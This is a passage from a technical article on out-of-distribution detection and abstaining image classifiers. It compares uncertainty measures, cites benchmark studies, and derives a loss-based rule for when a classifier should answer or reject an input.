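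High mutual information does not necessarily call for novelty rejection, even though the decomposition seems to fit the two kinds of rejection well. Hendrickx and colleagues relate ambiguity rejection to aleatoric uncertainty or to a model of the wrong kind, and novelty rejection to the epistemic uncertainty that comes from too little data. But they also treat disagreement within an ensemble as a sign of ambiguity, and say that ordinary ensembles of classifiers cannot support novelty rejection because they contain no information about the density of the training data. A novel input may be risky because of a lack of data, but the classifiers will not necessarily disagree about it.

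### Objections to the decomposition

Mutual information is also an odd measure of ignorance, because it can be higher when more is known. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) compares two states of knowledge about θ, the probability that a picture shows a dog. In the first, every θ between 0 and 1 is equally plausible, and the total uncertainty of 1 bit splits into 0.72 bits of expected entropy and 0.28 bits of mutual information. In the second, θ is either 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the mutual information is 1 bit. The second state rules out every value in between, yet its mutual information, which is supposed to measure epistemic uncertainty, is more than three times as high. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than it measures ignorance.

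They also question whether the two parts should simply add up. The expected entropy is an average over the model's current distribution of possible predictions, so it depends on what the model has learned. In their CIFAR-10 experiments it fell as the training set grew, although the images were no less noisy.

In a small OOD test, Wimmer and colleagues trained classifiers to tell tall rectangles from wide ones. When they then showed the classifiers irregular polygons, uncertainty rose. With a Laplace approximation, which places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights, almost all of the increase was in the mutual information, the epistemic part. With a deep ensemble, both the epistemic and aleatoric parts increased. So whether only epistemic uncertainty rises on unfamiliar inputs, as Kendall and Gal claim, depends on the method. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking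 Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, call the implications of that claim misleading. They argue that researchers use "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many different quantities, and that mutual information is only an estimate, sometimes a very poor one, of how much uncertainty further data would remove.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example in which more data of the same kind does not reduce epistemic uncertainty. Inputs are either 0 or 1, but every training input is 0, with a label decided by a coin toss. The label at input 1 is a fixed bit J that the learner does not know. The mutual information between J and the label at input 1 stays at 1 bit however many examples arrive at input 0. A single labelled example at input 1 would reduce it to zero.

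An ensemble may fail to show this uncertainty. In a noisier version of the problem, the true mutual information was 0.53 bits. Young trained ensembles of eight small networks on this problem, and the mutual information computed from their predictions fell from 0.33 bits early in training to 0.0005 bits at the end. The best single prediction at input 1 gives both outcomes equal probability, and every network learned to make it. The decomposition therefore classes the uncertainty as aleatoric, but total entropy is still high, so a system that abstains when total uncertainty is high would refuse the input.

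Young also analyses ensembles of linear models with more weights than training examples, as a simplified version of ordinary deep ensembles. The variance among members at input x equals α²‖Px‖², where α is the scale of the random starting weights and Px is the part of x orthogonal to all the training inputs. Doubling α quadruples the variance without changing what the models have learned from the data. This is a serious problem for using the variance to measure the amount of uncertainty. It matters less for OOD detection, because α is the same for every input and so does not affect their ranking, which depends on ‖Px‖, a measure of one kind of unfamiliarity.

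### Scores that need only one network

Most OOD detectors use a single trained classifier. Some work from its logits, as MSP does. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives the same probabilities for the logits (10, 0) and (3, −7). The maximum logit distinguishes them, since it is 10 for one and 3 for the other. So does the energy score, which in the convention where higher means more familiar is

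log Σₖ exp(zₖ)

where zₖ is the logit of class k. It is close to the maximum logit when one class dominates. The hope is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker evidence for every class. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a similar method from 2000, which rejected inputs that barely activated any output neuron, and they warn that such methods cannot guarantee catching every novelty.

Other detectors use the features, the numbers in the network's last layer before the logits. The best-known is the Mahalanobis score,

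s(x) = −min_c (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)

where e(x) is the feature vector of x, μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, and Σ is the covariance of the features. It measures the distance to the nearest class average, and a deviation counts for less in directions where the training features vary a lot.

### Label uncertainty and OOD uncertainty

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that using a classifier's uncertainty to detect unfamiliar inputs is misconceived. A classifier's logits reflect label uncertainty, which is doubt about which of the known classes is right. OOD detection requires the probability that the input came from another distribution. These can differ, since a classifier may be unsure about a familiar but ambiguous input, or confident about an unfamiliar one.

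To test familiar but ambiguous inputs, Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs that human annotators judged to show more than one of the 1,000 classes. Networks were much less certain about these photographs than about other ImageNet images, as they should be when several answers are right. Li and colleagues then compared the ambiguous photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside the 1,000. Scores based on the logits separated the two groups with an AUROC of only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. An abstaining classifier might reasonably refuse to label the ambiguous photographs, but an OOD detector that flags them is wrong because they show familiar classes.

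To measure how often networks give confident answers on unfamiliar inputs, researchers tested 14 networks with ImageNet as the familiar data. The unfamiliar data were photographs of plants and animals, pictures of textures, and the ImageNet-OOD dataset. They set each threshold so that 95% of the familiar images passed, then counted how many unfamiliar ones also passed. With maximum softmax probability (MSP), 66.5% passed on average. The maximum logit, energy and entropy scores also let through more than 60%. A random score would let through 95%, so these scores contain some information about familiarity, but not enough to use them alone where a missed OOD input is dangerous. On striped textures, all the logit-based scores did about as badly as chance.

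The same happened with a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another. It accepted about 95% of examples from a different collection made of image captions, so it detected them no better than chance. However, those examples use the same three labels as the training data, so this is a covariate shift, and a user who only wants correct answers might want the model to accept them.

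### What the features leave out

Li and colleagues argue that using features instead of logits does not solve the problem, because nothing in training makes a network learn features that its task does not need. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, reaching 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. The training task had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost completely. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the familiar classes with an AUROC of 0.537.

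To find out how much of the failure comes from the features and how much from the score, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, directly on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector could not have the unfamiliar images in advance. Even the oracle made errors on the harder data sets. Its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was still more than 5 percentage points short of perfect with the largest network they tested, DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a vision transformer trained on internet-scale data.

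This shortfall is better read as an estimate of what the features leave out. Li and colleagues call it irreducible, which is too strong because their oracle can only draw a flat boundary through the feature space. The Mahalanobis score draws curved boundaries, and a more flexible classifier might separate some images that the oracle could not.

Detection also suffers when useful features are present but hard to pick out. Li and colleagues used both familiar and unfamiliar images to find the directions in feature space that mattered most, and computed the Mahalanobis score from those alone. This raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions for detecting ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on plants and animals, so an engineer cannot choose the directions in advance without knowing what kind of unfamiliar input to expect. Adding the Mahalanobis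 score to MSP helped some networks on textures but did not clearly help elsewhere.

A study of fetal ultrasound shows how much depends on the training task. Wong, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Classification Task and Distribution Shift Type on OOD Detection*, trained networks on one collection of scans to do four different jobs:

- name the part of the body in view (abdomen, brain, femur or thorax)
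- identify which of three scanner models took the image
- identify the image type, such as colour Doppler
- predict the mother's body-mass-index group

Combining each task with eight uncertainty quantification methods and five random starting points produced 160 classifiers. Clinicians want the classifier that names the body part, so its uncertainty would be the usual choice for detecting out-of-distribution scans.

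With almost every UQ method, uncertainty from the scanner classifiers was best at detecting scans from other hospitals, including images taken in Africa with less advanced equipment. The body-part classifiers were by far the best at detecting scans from the original collection that showed other body parts. The scanner classifiers were slightly better on unfamiliar body parts from a second collection, which Wong and colleagues suggest is because some of those images came from different probes or settings. A network trained to recognise scanners learns about texture and noise, while one trained to recognise body parts learns mostly about shape.

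They then used each kind of uncertainty to decide when the body-part classifier should abstain on scans from the other hospitals. The scanner classifiers had been better at detecting that the scans came from elsewhere, but they were generally worse at identifying which ones the body-part classifier would misclassify.

*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why a classifier may miss a change of domain. If every training image is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help predict which disease it shows, so training that keeps only information useful for predicting the labels discards it. The paper proves that in this idealised case the features contain no information about the domain. Real networks usually discard only part of this information, which fits the ultrasound results, where the body-part classifiers were weaker at detecting new equipment.

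### More data, outliers and density models

Li and colleagues object to replacing a single network with a Bayesian method or an ensemble to detect unfamiliar inputs, because epistemic uncertainty should shrink as familiar data accumulate. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs, the distribution over weights collapses to a point and all plausible networks make the same predictions. Mutual information is then zero on every input, even a photograph of an aeroplane, which is still unfamiliar. They tested this using a classifier with a Bayesian last layer, trained on aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training set grew, OOD detection got worse and approached the performance of an ordinary network.

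The experiment shows that this can happen, but the general argument relies on the assumption that familiar data eventually determine all of the weights. That assumption is plausible for a single linear layer with a fixed set of features, but it fails in Young's example because no amount of data at input 0 reveals the label at input 1. Exact Bayesian inference with a flexible enough model could therefore remain uncertain about aeroplanes regardless of how much familiar data it used, though the approximations used in practice might not.

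Outlier exposure takes a more direct approach and shows the network unfamiliar examples during training. *AP-OOD* (2026) describes the method as using a large and diverse set of outliers as a stand-in for the unfamiliar inputs that will come later. The training loss is

L = E_in[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α · E_out[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, x′ is an outlier, u gives every class the same probability, and α sets the weight of the outliers. The network learns to classify the familiar images and to be as unsure as possible about the outliers.

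When Li and colleagues applied this to a CIFAR-10 network, it detected most kinds of new classes better, though not handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used as outliers. The network also became less accurate on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and its accuracy fell by more than 10% on images with a covariate shift, such as corrupted versions of the same ten classes. Training it to be unsure about a wide range of pictures apparently also worsened its answers on unusual pictures that it could otherwise have classified. This makes the method a poor choice for a user who mainly wants the network to cope with noisy cameras.

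They also tried adding an "other" class. The network learned to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, in "other", but failed to do the same with hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Another option is to leave out the classifier and model the density p(x) of the familiar inputs directly, flagging whatever has a low density. This seems closer to what OOD detection requires, but it supplies only half of the answer. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that x is OOD are proportional to

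p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

and a model of the familiar data gives only the denominator.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with familiar data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and unfamiliar data from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. A model that matches the familiar distribution exactly rates −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although unfamiliar values are much more common around 2. A model with a far lower mean, say −1,000, fits the familiar data very badly but ranks smaller numbers as more familiar, which is the right order. The accurate model has an AUROC of about 0.86 and the badly fitting one about 0.92.

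Density models can also be sensitive to irrelevant details. Suppose that half of the training pictures show dogs of 1,000 equally common breeds, and the other half show cats of 10 equally common breeds. A model that learns the frequency of each breed gives any particular dog a probability 100 times lower than any particular cat. It therefore ranks dogs as more unusual than cats, which is no help in detecting aeroplanes.

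Li and colleagues found the same conflict in real data. They gradually replaced the covariance in the density model behind the Mahalanobis score with a cruder one. As they did, the model described ImageNet features less well but got steadily better at detecting ImageNet-OOD. A diffusion model, the kind of network used to generate images, failed badly at detecting textures but did reasonably well on plants and animals.

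The missing numerator affects every detector trained only on familiar data, whether or not it uses a classifier. Such a detector has to rely on some assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like, and it will work when that assumption happens to hold. Li and colleagues therefore make a stronger case against a universal detector than against classifiers in particular.

### Where uncertainty does detect unfamiliar inputs

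In many tests, a classifier's uncertainty reveals unfamiliar inputs reasonably well. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tried to detect images from three other data sets. With deep ensembles, mutual information had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.87 on all three. A measure that counts only disagreement about the most likely class scored between 0.76 and 0.78, because it ignores large differences in confidence between members that choose the same class. The comparison covers only epistemic measures, so it does not show that mutual information is better than MSP.

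In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call deep ensembles the gold standard for uncertainty and also rate "distance-aware" networks as top-tier for OOD detection. These networks need only one pass per input. Extra training constraints discourage them from mapping very different inputs to the same features, and distance or density in feature space then serves as the uncertainty. This is a sensible response to the overlap between cats and dogs, but the network still depends on its training task. Wong and colleagues included two such methods among their eight, and the scanner task still had a large effect.

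Another advantage of feature distances is that they can be insensitive to ambiguity. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) compared uncertainty scores with how much human annotators disagreed about each image, and found that the Mahalanobis score was uncorrelated with their disagreement. Such a score should be less likely to flag a familiar photograph merely because it has several possible labels. The paper also found that the estimates from the entropy decomposition did poorly in practice.

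Larger networks and broader training data usually improve OOD detection. Across 54 networks, Li and colleagues found that those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at detecting OOD images with MSP. With ResNet-18, a small network, MSP accepted 83% of ImageNet-OOD images as familiar, compared with 56% for DINOv2 ViT-G/14. Some of the gains on this test arose because the networks had already seen similar images, even though the test images were outside the classifier's list of classes. ImageNet-OOD is drawn from a larger collection, ImageNet-21K, and the networks that improved most had trained on that collection before learning the 1,000 classes.

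More recent networks still have this difficulty. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) introduces a set of OOD images drawn from ImageNet's own validation set. With thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images, every supervised set-up also accepted most of the OOD images. Variants of the Mahalanobis score were the best detectors for six of the eight networks, but the paper describes their lead over the next-best detectors as marginal. The lead was 2.8 percentage points for DINOv3-7B, a newer relative of DINOv2.

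In ensembles, larger networks can weaken the epistemic signal. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that epistemic uncertainty collapsed in large models and sometimes also when there was little training data, where theory predicts that it should be high. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) found that mutual information fell as networks became wider, on both familiar and unfamiliar images. Yet its OOD detection improved slightly for networks trained on handwritten digits, because the inputs kept their ranking even though the values shrank. OOD detection deteriorated significantly, however, for Fellaji and Pennerath's networks trained on CIFAR-10.

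Some poor results come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found a benchmark whose "OOD" set included a class on which the network had trained. Correcting the mistake raised the AUROC from 0.326, which is worse than chance, to 0.911. The paper presents this as a complement to Li and colleagues' critique, not a rebuttal, because a mislabelled benchmark can be repaired, unlike missing features. Hofman and colleagues also cite the critique and caution that the success of mutual information may depend on the kinds of unfamiliar images in their tests.

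They prove that a classifier that can abstain should answer inputs in order of expected loss, lowest first. When all mistakes are equally bad, that means ranking inputs by the top probability of the averaged prediction, which reflects total uncertainty. They do not recommend mutual information for abstention. Like any score based on epistemic uncertainty alone, it would let the classifier answer on the blurred animal. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) found the same difference in an experiment with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. Mutual information was better at detecting the CIFAR-10 images, while MSP was better at finding the CIFAR-100 images that the ensemble got wrong.

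## Is an unfamiliar input the same as a likely mistake?

A network can misclassify a familiar picture and classify an unfamiliar one correctly. If we count cartoons as OOD for the moment, the four pictures of cats, dogs and an aeroplane fill a two-by-two table of familiar or unfamiliar against correctly or incorrectly classified.

| | Network is right | Network is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | Clear cat; blurred animal, if the guess succeeds | Blurred animal, if the guess fails |
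| Out-of-distribution | Cartoon cat, if the network calls it a cat | Aeroplane; cartoon cat, if the network calls it a dog |

An ideal OOD detector rejects every input in the bottom row, and an ideal abstaining classifier rejects every input in the right-hand column. Both accept the clear cat and reject the aeroplane, but only the abstaining classifier rejects ID mistakes, and only the OOD detector rejects OOD inputs that the network gets right.

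Suppose the network classifies 1,000 pictures with these results.

| Pictures | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 800 photographs of cats and dogs | 760 | 40 |
| 100 cartoons of cats and dogs | 70 | 30 |
| 100 aeroplanes | 0 | 100 |

A perfect OOD detector rejects the 200 cartoons and aeroplanes. This catches 130 of the 170 mistakes, or 76%, and discards 70 correct answers. If we keep the same network and pictures but count cartoons as in-distribution, the detector rejects only the aeroplanes. It then discards no correct answers but catches only 59% of the mistakes.

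The blurred animal appears in two cells because the network can only guess. No confidence score can separate the right guesses from the wrong ones, so a real system that abstains on such pictures also loses the half the network would have guessed correctly.

### Failure labels and outlier labels

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) separates the two questions by the label that a score has to predict. The failure label is 1 when the classifier's prediction f(x) differs from the true class y and 0 otherwise, so it depends on the input, its true class and the particular classifier. The outlier label is 1 when the input comes from outside the training distribution, regardless of the classifier.

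Retraining a network on the same data changes which inputs are labelled as failures, but not which are labelled as outliers. Adding cartoons to the training set can change both sets of labels.

Averly and Chao (2023) show in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection* how much the failure labels depend on the classifier. They compared a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet with one from CLIP, a family of networks that learned from more diverse data and can classify images using only the names of the classes. All the test images below show ImageNet classes, but with a covariate shift.

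| Test images | ResNet-50 accuracy | CLIP-ResNet-50 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs collected a decade later | 72.4% | 59.5% |
| Sketches | 24.1% | 35.5% |
| Art, cartoons and other renditions | 36.2% | 60.6% |
| Photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong | 0.0% | 22.8% |

Averly and Chao then set an MSP threshold for each network that accepted 95% of ordinary ImageNet images. ResNet-50 accepted 71.6% of the renditions and CLIP accepted 92.3%. If the aim is to reject every rendition, CLIP's confidence works less well than ResNet-50's. But CLIP classifies far more of the renditions correctly, so many of its acceptances are desirable. Still, CLIP must have both accepted and misclassified at least 31.7% of the renditions.

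Failure labels make it harder to compare methods that change the classifier. Jaeger and colleagues point out that each such method creates its own test set, because the labels depend on which inputs the classifier gets wrong. A method that makes the classifier less accurate may add mistakes that are easy to detect, which can raise its detection score even though the system has become worse.

### Where outliers begin

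Outlier labels don't have this problem, but someone has to decide where the training distribution ends. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) illustrate the difficulty in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* by brightening CIFAR-10 images. Their network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, 80.4% at twice the brightness, 55.2% at three times and 37.9% at four times. These results don't determine the brightness at which an image becomes OOD.

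Jaeger and colleagues describe a classifier that distinguishes apes from bears and is then shown a kind of ape missing from its training data. An image of a house number is clearly an outlier for this classifier, but whether the new ape is one depends on how much variation we allow within "ape".

According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), most researchers take OOD to mean new classes, but some also want to reject inputs with covariate shift because it usually reduces accuracy. Averly and Chao observe that each convention amounts to an assumption about the classifier. Rejecting all shifted images makes sense if the classifier always gets them wrong, and accepting them all makes sense if it always gets them right. In their table, only ResNet-50 on the specially chosen photographs fits either assumption.

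New classes have borderline cases too. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023), in *ImageNet-OOD*, consider a classifier trained on dogs and vehicles. It may have learned to tell animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably a new kind of animal rather than a new class. They removed classes with this problem from their collection of new-class photographs, along with classes that people could not reliably tell apart, such as violins and violas.

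Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers can avoid these disputes by using failure labels, which they consider unambiguous. Failure labels are clearer for most images, but assigning one still requires knowing the image's true class. Guérin and colleagues themselves ask whether a heavily brightened picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. People who disagree about that will also disagree about whether a network that classifies it as a dog has made a mistake.

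### How many mistakes a perfect OOD detector would catch

Guérin and colleagues treat OOD detection as a stand-in for the problem that matters in safety-critical systems, which is rejecting wrong predictions. They call that problem out-of-model-scope detection, where the scope of a classifier is the set of inputs it gets right. To test the stand-in, they used three image collections as familiar data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers. They paired each with nine OOD sets:

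- three collections showing new classes
- three covariate shifts, made by brightening, blurring or pixelating the familiar images
- three adversarial attacks, which make small changes to an image designed to cause a mistake

With two networks for each pair, this gave 54 scenarios. Guérin and colleagues knew which images were OOD, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of the network's mistakes it rejected.

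Across the 18 new-class scenarios, a perfect OOD detector caught a median of less than 93% of the mistakes, and those it missed were all on familiar images. It missed even more under covariate shifts and attacks. Its rejections of new-class images were all justified, because a network cannot name a class it does not have. In the other scenarios, it also rejected many correct answers.

The 7% figure depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are. If a share π of the inputs comes from new classes and the network is wrong on a share e of the rest, a perfect OOD detector catches this fraction of all mistakes:

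π / (π + (1 − π)e)

Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of the inputs from classes it was trained on. An OOD detector that flags every input from a new class, and nothing else, catches 95% of the classifier's mistakes when half of the inputs come from new classes, but only 17% when 1% of them do. Many deployed systems presumably meet new classes rarely. For them, a benchmark with a large share of OOD images overstates how many mistakes OOD detection would prevent.

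Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that the rankings depended on whether the detectors were scored on catching the networks' mistakes or catching OOD images. One of them, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects any input whose features fall outside. It caught the largest share of the mistakes but did not stand out in the same way at catching OOD images.

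Whether a detector is meant to flag OOD inputs or mistakes also affects how to build it. One of Guérin and colleagues' networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. These images are in-distribution by definition, so an OOD detector should learn to accept them, but a detector of mistakes should not. When Guérin and colleagues built a simple version of Outside-the-Box without misclassified training images, the average share of mistakes it caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of its rejections that were mistakes stayed at about 68%.

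### How far real detectors separate the two

*One Model, Many Behaviors* directly tests whether OOD detectors merely find inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) applied 21 existing detectors to 56 versions of ResNet-50, each trained on ImageNet in a different way. They scored correctly and incorrectly classified ImageNet images separately. The table gives average AUROCs for three of the scores, with the first-named group as the positives.

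| Score | Right ID against wrong ID | Right ID against OOD | Wrong ID against OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| KNN | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

KNN measures how far an input's features are from those of its nearest neighbours in the training set, and GRAM uses statistics of the features from many layers of the network. GRAM detected OOD images well but was no better than chance at telling the classifier's right answers on ID images from its wrong ones, which is much how an OOD detector should behave. MSP was good at finding mistakes but often confused misclassified ImageNet images with OOD ones.

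A score can therefore improve at OOD detection by ranking misclassified inputs higher. Yang and colleagues found this when they compared MSP with the maximum logit on their new-class photographs. The maximum logit had a slightly higher AUROC for separating ImageNet from new classes (0.805 compared with 0.798), but it was no better at separating correctly classified ImageNet images from new classes (0.863 compared with 0.869). The gain came from misclassified ImageNet images, which it ranked above new-class photographs more often than MSP did. As a result, it was worse at separating right ID answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.777 compared with 0.864 for MSP. Switching from MSP to the maximum logit would improve the OOD benchmark result but leave a user who wants fewer mistakes worse off.

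Yang and colleagues also measured how many correctly classified images each detector rejects when its threshold is set to reject 75% of the new-class photographs.

| Score | Ordinary ImageNet images | Corrupted images | Art, cartoons and other renditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 18.0% | 53.6% | 41.9% |
| Energy | 19.3% | 67.4% | 61.2% |
| KNN | 57.8% | 92.3% | 83.1% |

KNN discarded more than 90% of the correct predictions on corrupted images. This is nearly perfect behaviour if corrupted images count as OOD, but it leaves few correct predictions if the classifier is meant to keep working in bad weather.

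### Discriminative models and novelty filters

An ordinary neural classifier is a discriminative model, meaning that it learns p(y | x), the probability of each class for a given input. A generative model of inputs and labels together learns

p(x, y) = p(y | x) · p(x)

Hendrickx and colleagues explain that a model of the joint distribution p(x, y) supports both novelty and ambiguity rejection. A low p(x) indicates novelty, and a p(y | x) with no clearly most probable class indicates ambiguity. A model of p(x) alone supports only novelty rejection, and a discriminative model supports only ambiguity rejection. However, the joint model is difficult to learn for high-dimensional data such as images, and part of the effort goes into modelling details that neither task needs.

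A one-dimensional example shows what the discriminative model lacks. Suppose every training input lies between −3 and 3, and the classifier has learned

p(dog | x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

At x = 0 the probability is 0.5, which shows that the input is ambiguous. It rises to 0.95 at x = 3 and to 0.999999998 at x = 20, which is far outside the training data. The most novel of the three inputs gets the highest confidence because the formula contains no information about where the training inputs were.

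A similar problem occurs with real images. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of benchmarks for medical imaging, includes a classifier that names surgical instruments. When it predicted "grasper", its average confidence was 79% on familiar images and 94% on images from another collection. The features of the unfamiliar images lay mostly near those of graspers. Scores based on the classifier's outputs had an average AUROC of 0.34, worse than chance, with familiar images as the positives.

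A discriminative model may detect some novel inputs, but its training gives no assurance that it will. Hendrickx and colleagues' conclusion that such a model cannot be used for novelty rejection is too strong, since MSP beats chance in many OOD tests. They also describe a rule for support vector machines, an older kind of discriminative classifier, that rejects inputs too far from the boundary between the classes. In the one-dimensional example, this rule would reject x = 20. But an aeroplane may happen to have the same features as an ordinary dog, which would put it at x = 2, where no rule based on x can reject it.

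An engineer can add a separate novelty filter in front of the classifier. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter works with any classifier, including one already in use, saves computation by keeping rejected inputs away from the classifier, and makes the reason for a rejection clear. But because the filter doesn't use the classifier's output, it lets the blurred animal through if the training set contained blurred pictures, and it may reject a cartoon that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

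Adding an OOD filter to a confidence score can help, but how much it helps depends on how different the unfamiliar inputs are from the training data. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) combined OOD scores with maximum softmax probability and found clear gains on far OOD images but little on near OOD ones. For a network trained on cats and dogs, we expect a filter to help more with aeroplanes than with foxes.

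It is also hard to say how safe a filter makes the system. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that engineers can measure how often a filter rejects familiar inputs, but not how often it catches unfamiliar ones in general, because no data set represents all unfamiliar inputs. The effect of a simpler check can be easier to measure. In the paper's example, a component is meant for use in Germany, and half of its out-of-scope use happens abroad. A location check that catches 99% of those cases catches at least 49.5% of all out-of-scope use.

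### Reasons to flag a correct answer

Guérin and colleagues count rejecting a correct answer as a loss because it makes the system available less often. There are still reasons to flag the input as OOD when the answer is correct, though most of them support a warning more than a refusal.

One reason is that guarantees on the error rate stop applying. For example, Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound does not cover an answer about a new kind of picture, even if the answer is right. A flag warns the user of this, but it does not restore the guarantee, because some unfamiliar inputs will pass the detector. If the error rate is 1% on the familiar pictures that the system answers, and 2% of all the pictures it answers are undetected aeroplanes, the overall error rate is 0.98 × 1% + 2%, or about 3%. The guarantee still covers some unusual pictures. If cartoons are rare but appear in the labelled sample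 at their normal rate, the bound on the average error already includes them.

In aviation, even a correct answer may be one that a pilot should not rely on if the system was not designed for the current conditions. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study software that finds the runway in camera images during landing. The European aviation regulator, EASA, wants developers to specify the operating conditions for which they designed such a system, and also stresses the need for OOD monitoring. Dario and colleagues therefore recommend separate monitors for violations of those conditions, for OOD inputs within them, and for abnormal behaviour of the model. They call the first two "threats" and acknowledge that a threat does not always cause a failure.

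OOD detectors' sensitivity to covariate shift can be useful when a sensor is failing. In the brightness experiment, the network still classified four in five images correctly at twice the normal brightness. A warning at that point could lead someone to repair the camera before accuracy fell to 38%. When Yang and colleagues zoomed in on a photograph of an ostrich, the classifier remained right and 98% confident. ViM, a score that combines features and logits, ranked the original above more than 99% of new-class photographs but the zoomed version above only 62%. It would be reasonable to check the lens after such a drop, even though the classifier had little reason to abstain. A detector that examines one image at a time would miss other faults, such as a camera that keeps sending the same normal picture.

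A benchmark can show that a flagged answer was correct, but someone using the system, who may never get the true label, usually can't tell and has to act on how often answers to similar inputs are right. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a mistake and 0.1 for abstaining. CLIP was right on 60.6% of the renditions, so answering all of them would incur an average penalty of 0.394 per image, almost four times the penalty for refusing. Refusing the whole group would be sensible even though most of the answers are right, unless a confidence score could pick out a subset with fewer than 10% mistakes. If the penalty for abstaining were 0.5, answering would be better.

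This calculation needs labelled renditions. When they are available, the model's accuracy on them is a better guide to likely mistakes than their being OOD, which weakens the case for flagging unfamiliarity itself. The flag is most useful for shifts that nobody anticipated, where there is no accuracy figure to use, but nobody has tested the detector on those shifts either.

An answer may also be right for the wrong reason. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes discarding a prediction if the network's internal features lack the content on which its output normally relies. An image can look normal and produce a confident output but still fail this test. The paper calls such inputs out of model scope even if the prediction is correct, whereas Guérin and colleagues would count a lucky guess as within scope. A practical advantage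 of the test is that it does not require the true answer, but whether it rejects the right predictions depends on how well researchers have identified the features that matter.

The last reason, that a new class has no right answer, does not justify flagging inputs that the classifier gets right. When OOD refers only to new classes, the cell for correctly classified OOD inputs is empty. The classifier then gets every aeroplane wrong, and an ideal abstaining classifier rejects them all without having to detect that they are unfamiliar.

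Knowing why an input was rejected is still useful. Yang and colleagues note that new-class detection helps with collecting data and with systems that keep learning after deployment. An engineer who receives a batch of rejected aeroplane pictures can label them and add a class to the network, but doing the same with blurred pictures of animals would waste time. If the system returns the same refusal for both, someone has to sort the pictures by hand.

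## What is the best rule for rejecting both mistakes and unfamiliar inputs?

A classifier in use may receive both blurred pictures of animals and pictures of aeroplanes, but for each picture it can only answer or refuse. We can find the best rule by comparing losses, as with Chow's rule, once we also set a loss for answering on an unfamiliar input.

### Deriving the rule

Suppose a share π of the inputs are OOD, which here means they belong to new classes. On an ID input, the loss is 0 for a right answer, 1 for a wrong answer and c for a rejection. On an OOD input, the loss is d for any answer and 0 for a rejection.

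Let r(x) be the probability that the classifier's answer is wrong if x is ID. Let λ(x) be the density ratio

λ(x) = p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)

which is 3 if inputs like x are three times as common among OOD inputs as among ID inputs. Finally, let q be the probability that x is ID. Answering costs q · r(x) + (1 − q) · d on average, and rejecting costs q · c, so answering is at least as cheap when

q · r(x) + (1 − q) · d ≤ q · c

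By Bayes' theorem, (1 − q)/q = λ(x) · π/(1 − π). Dividing both sides by q therefore gives the rule: answer if and only if

r(x) + (πd / (1 − π)) · λ(x) ≤ c

With c = 0.2, π = 0.1 and d = 1, the density ratio has a weight of 0.111.

| Input | r(x) | λ(x) | Left side of the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.106 | Answer |
| B | 0.05 | 3 | 0.383 | Reject |
| C | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.261 | Reject |

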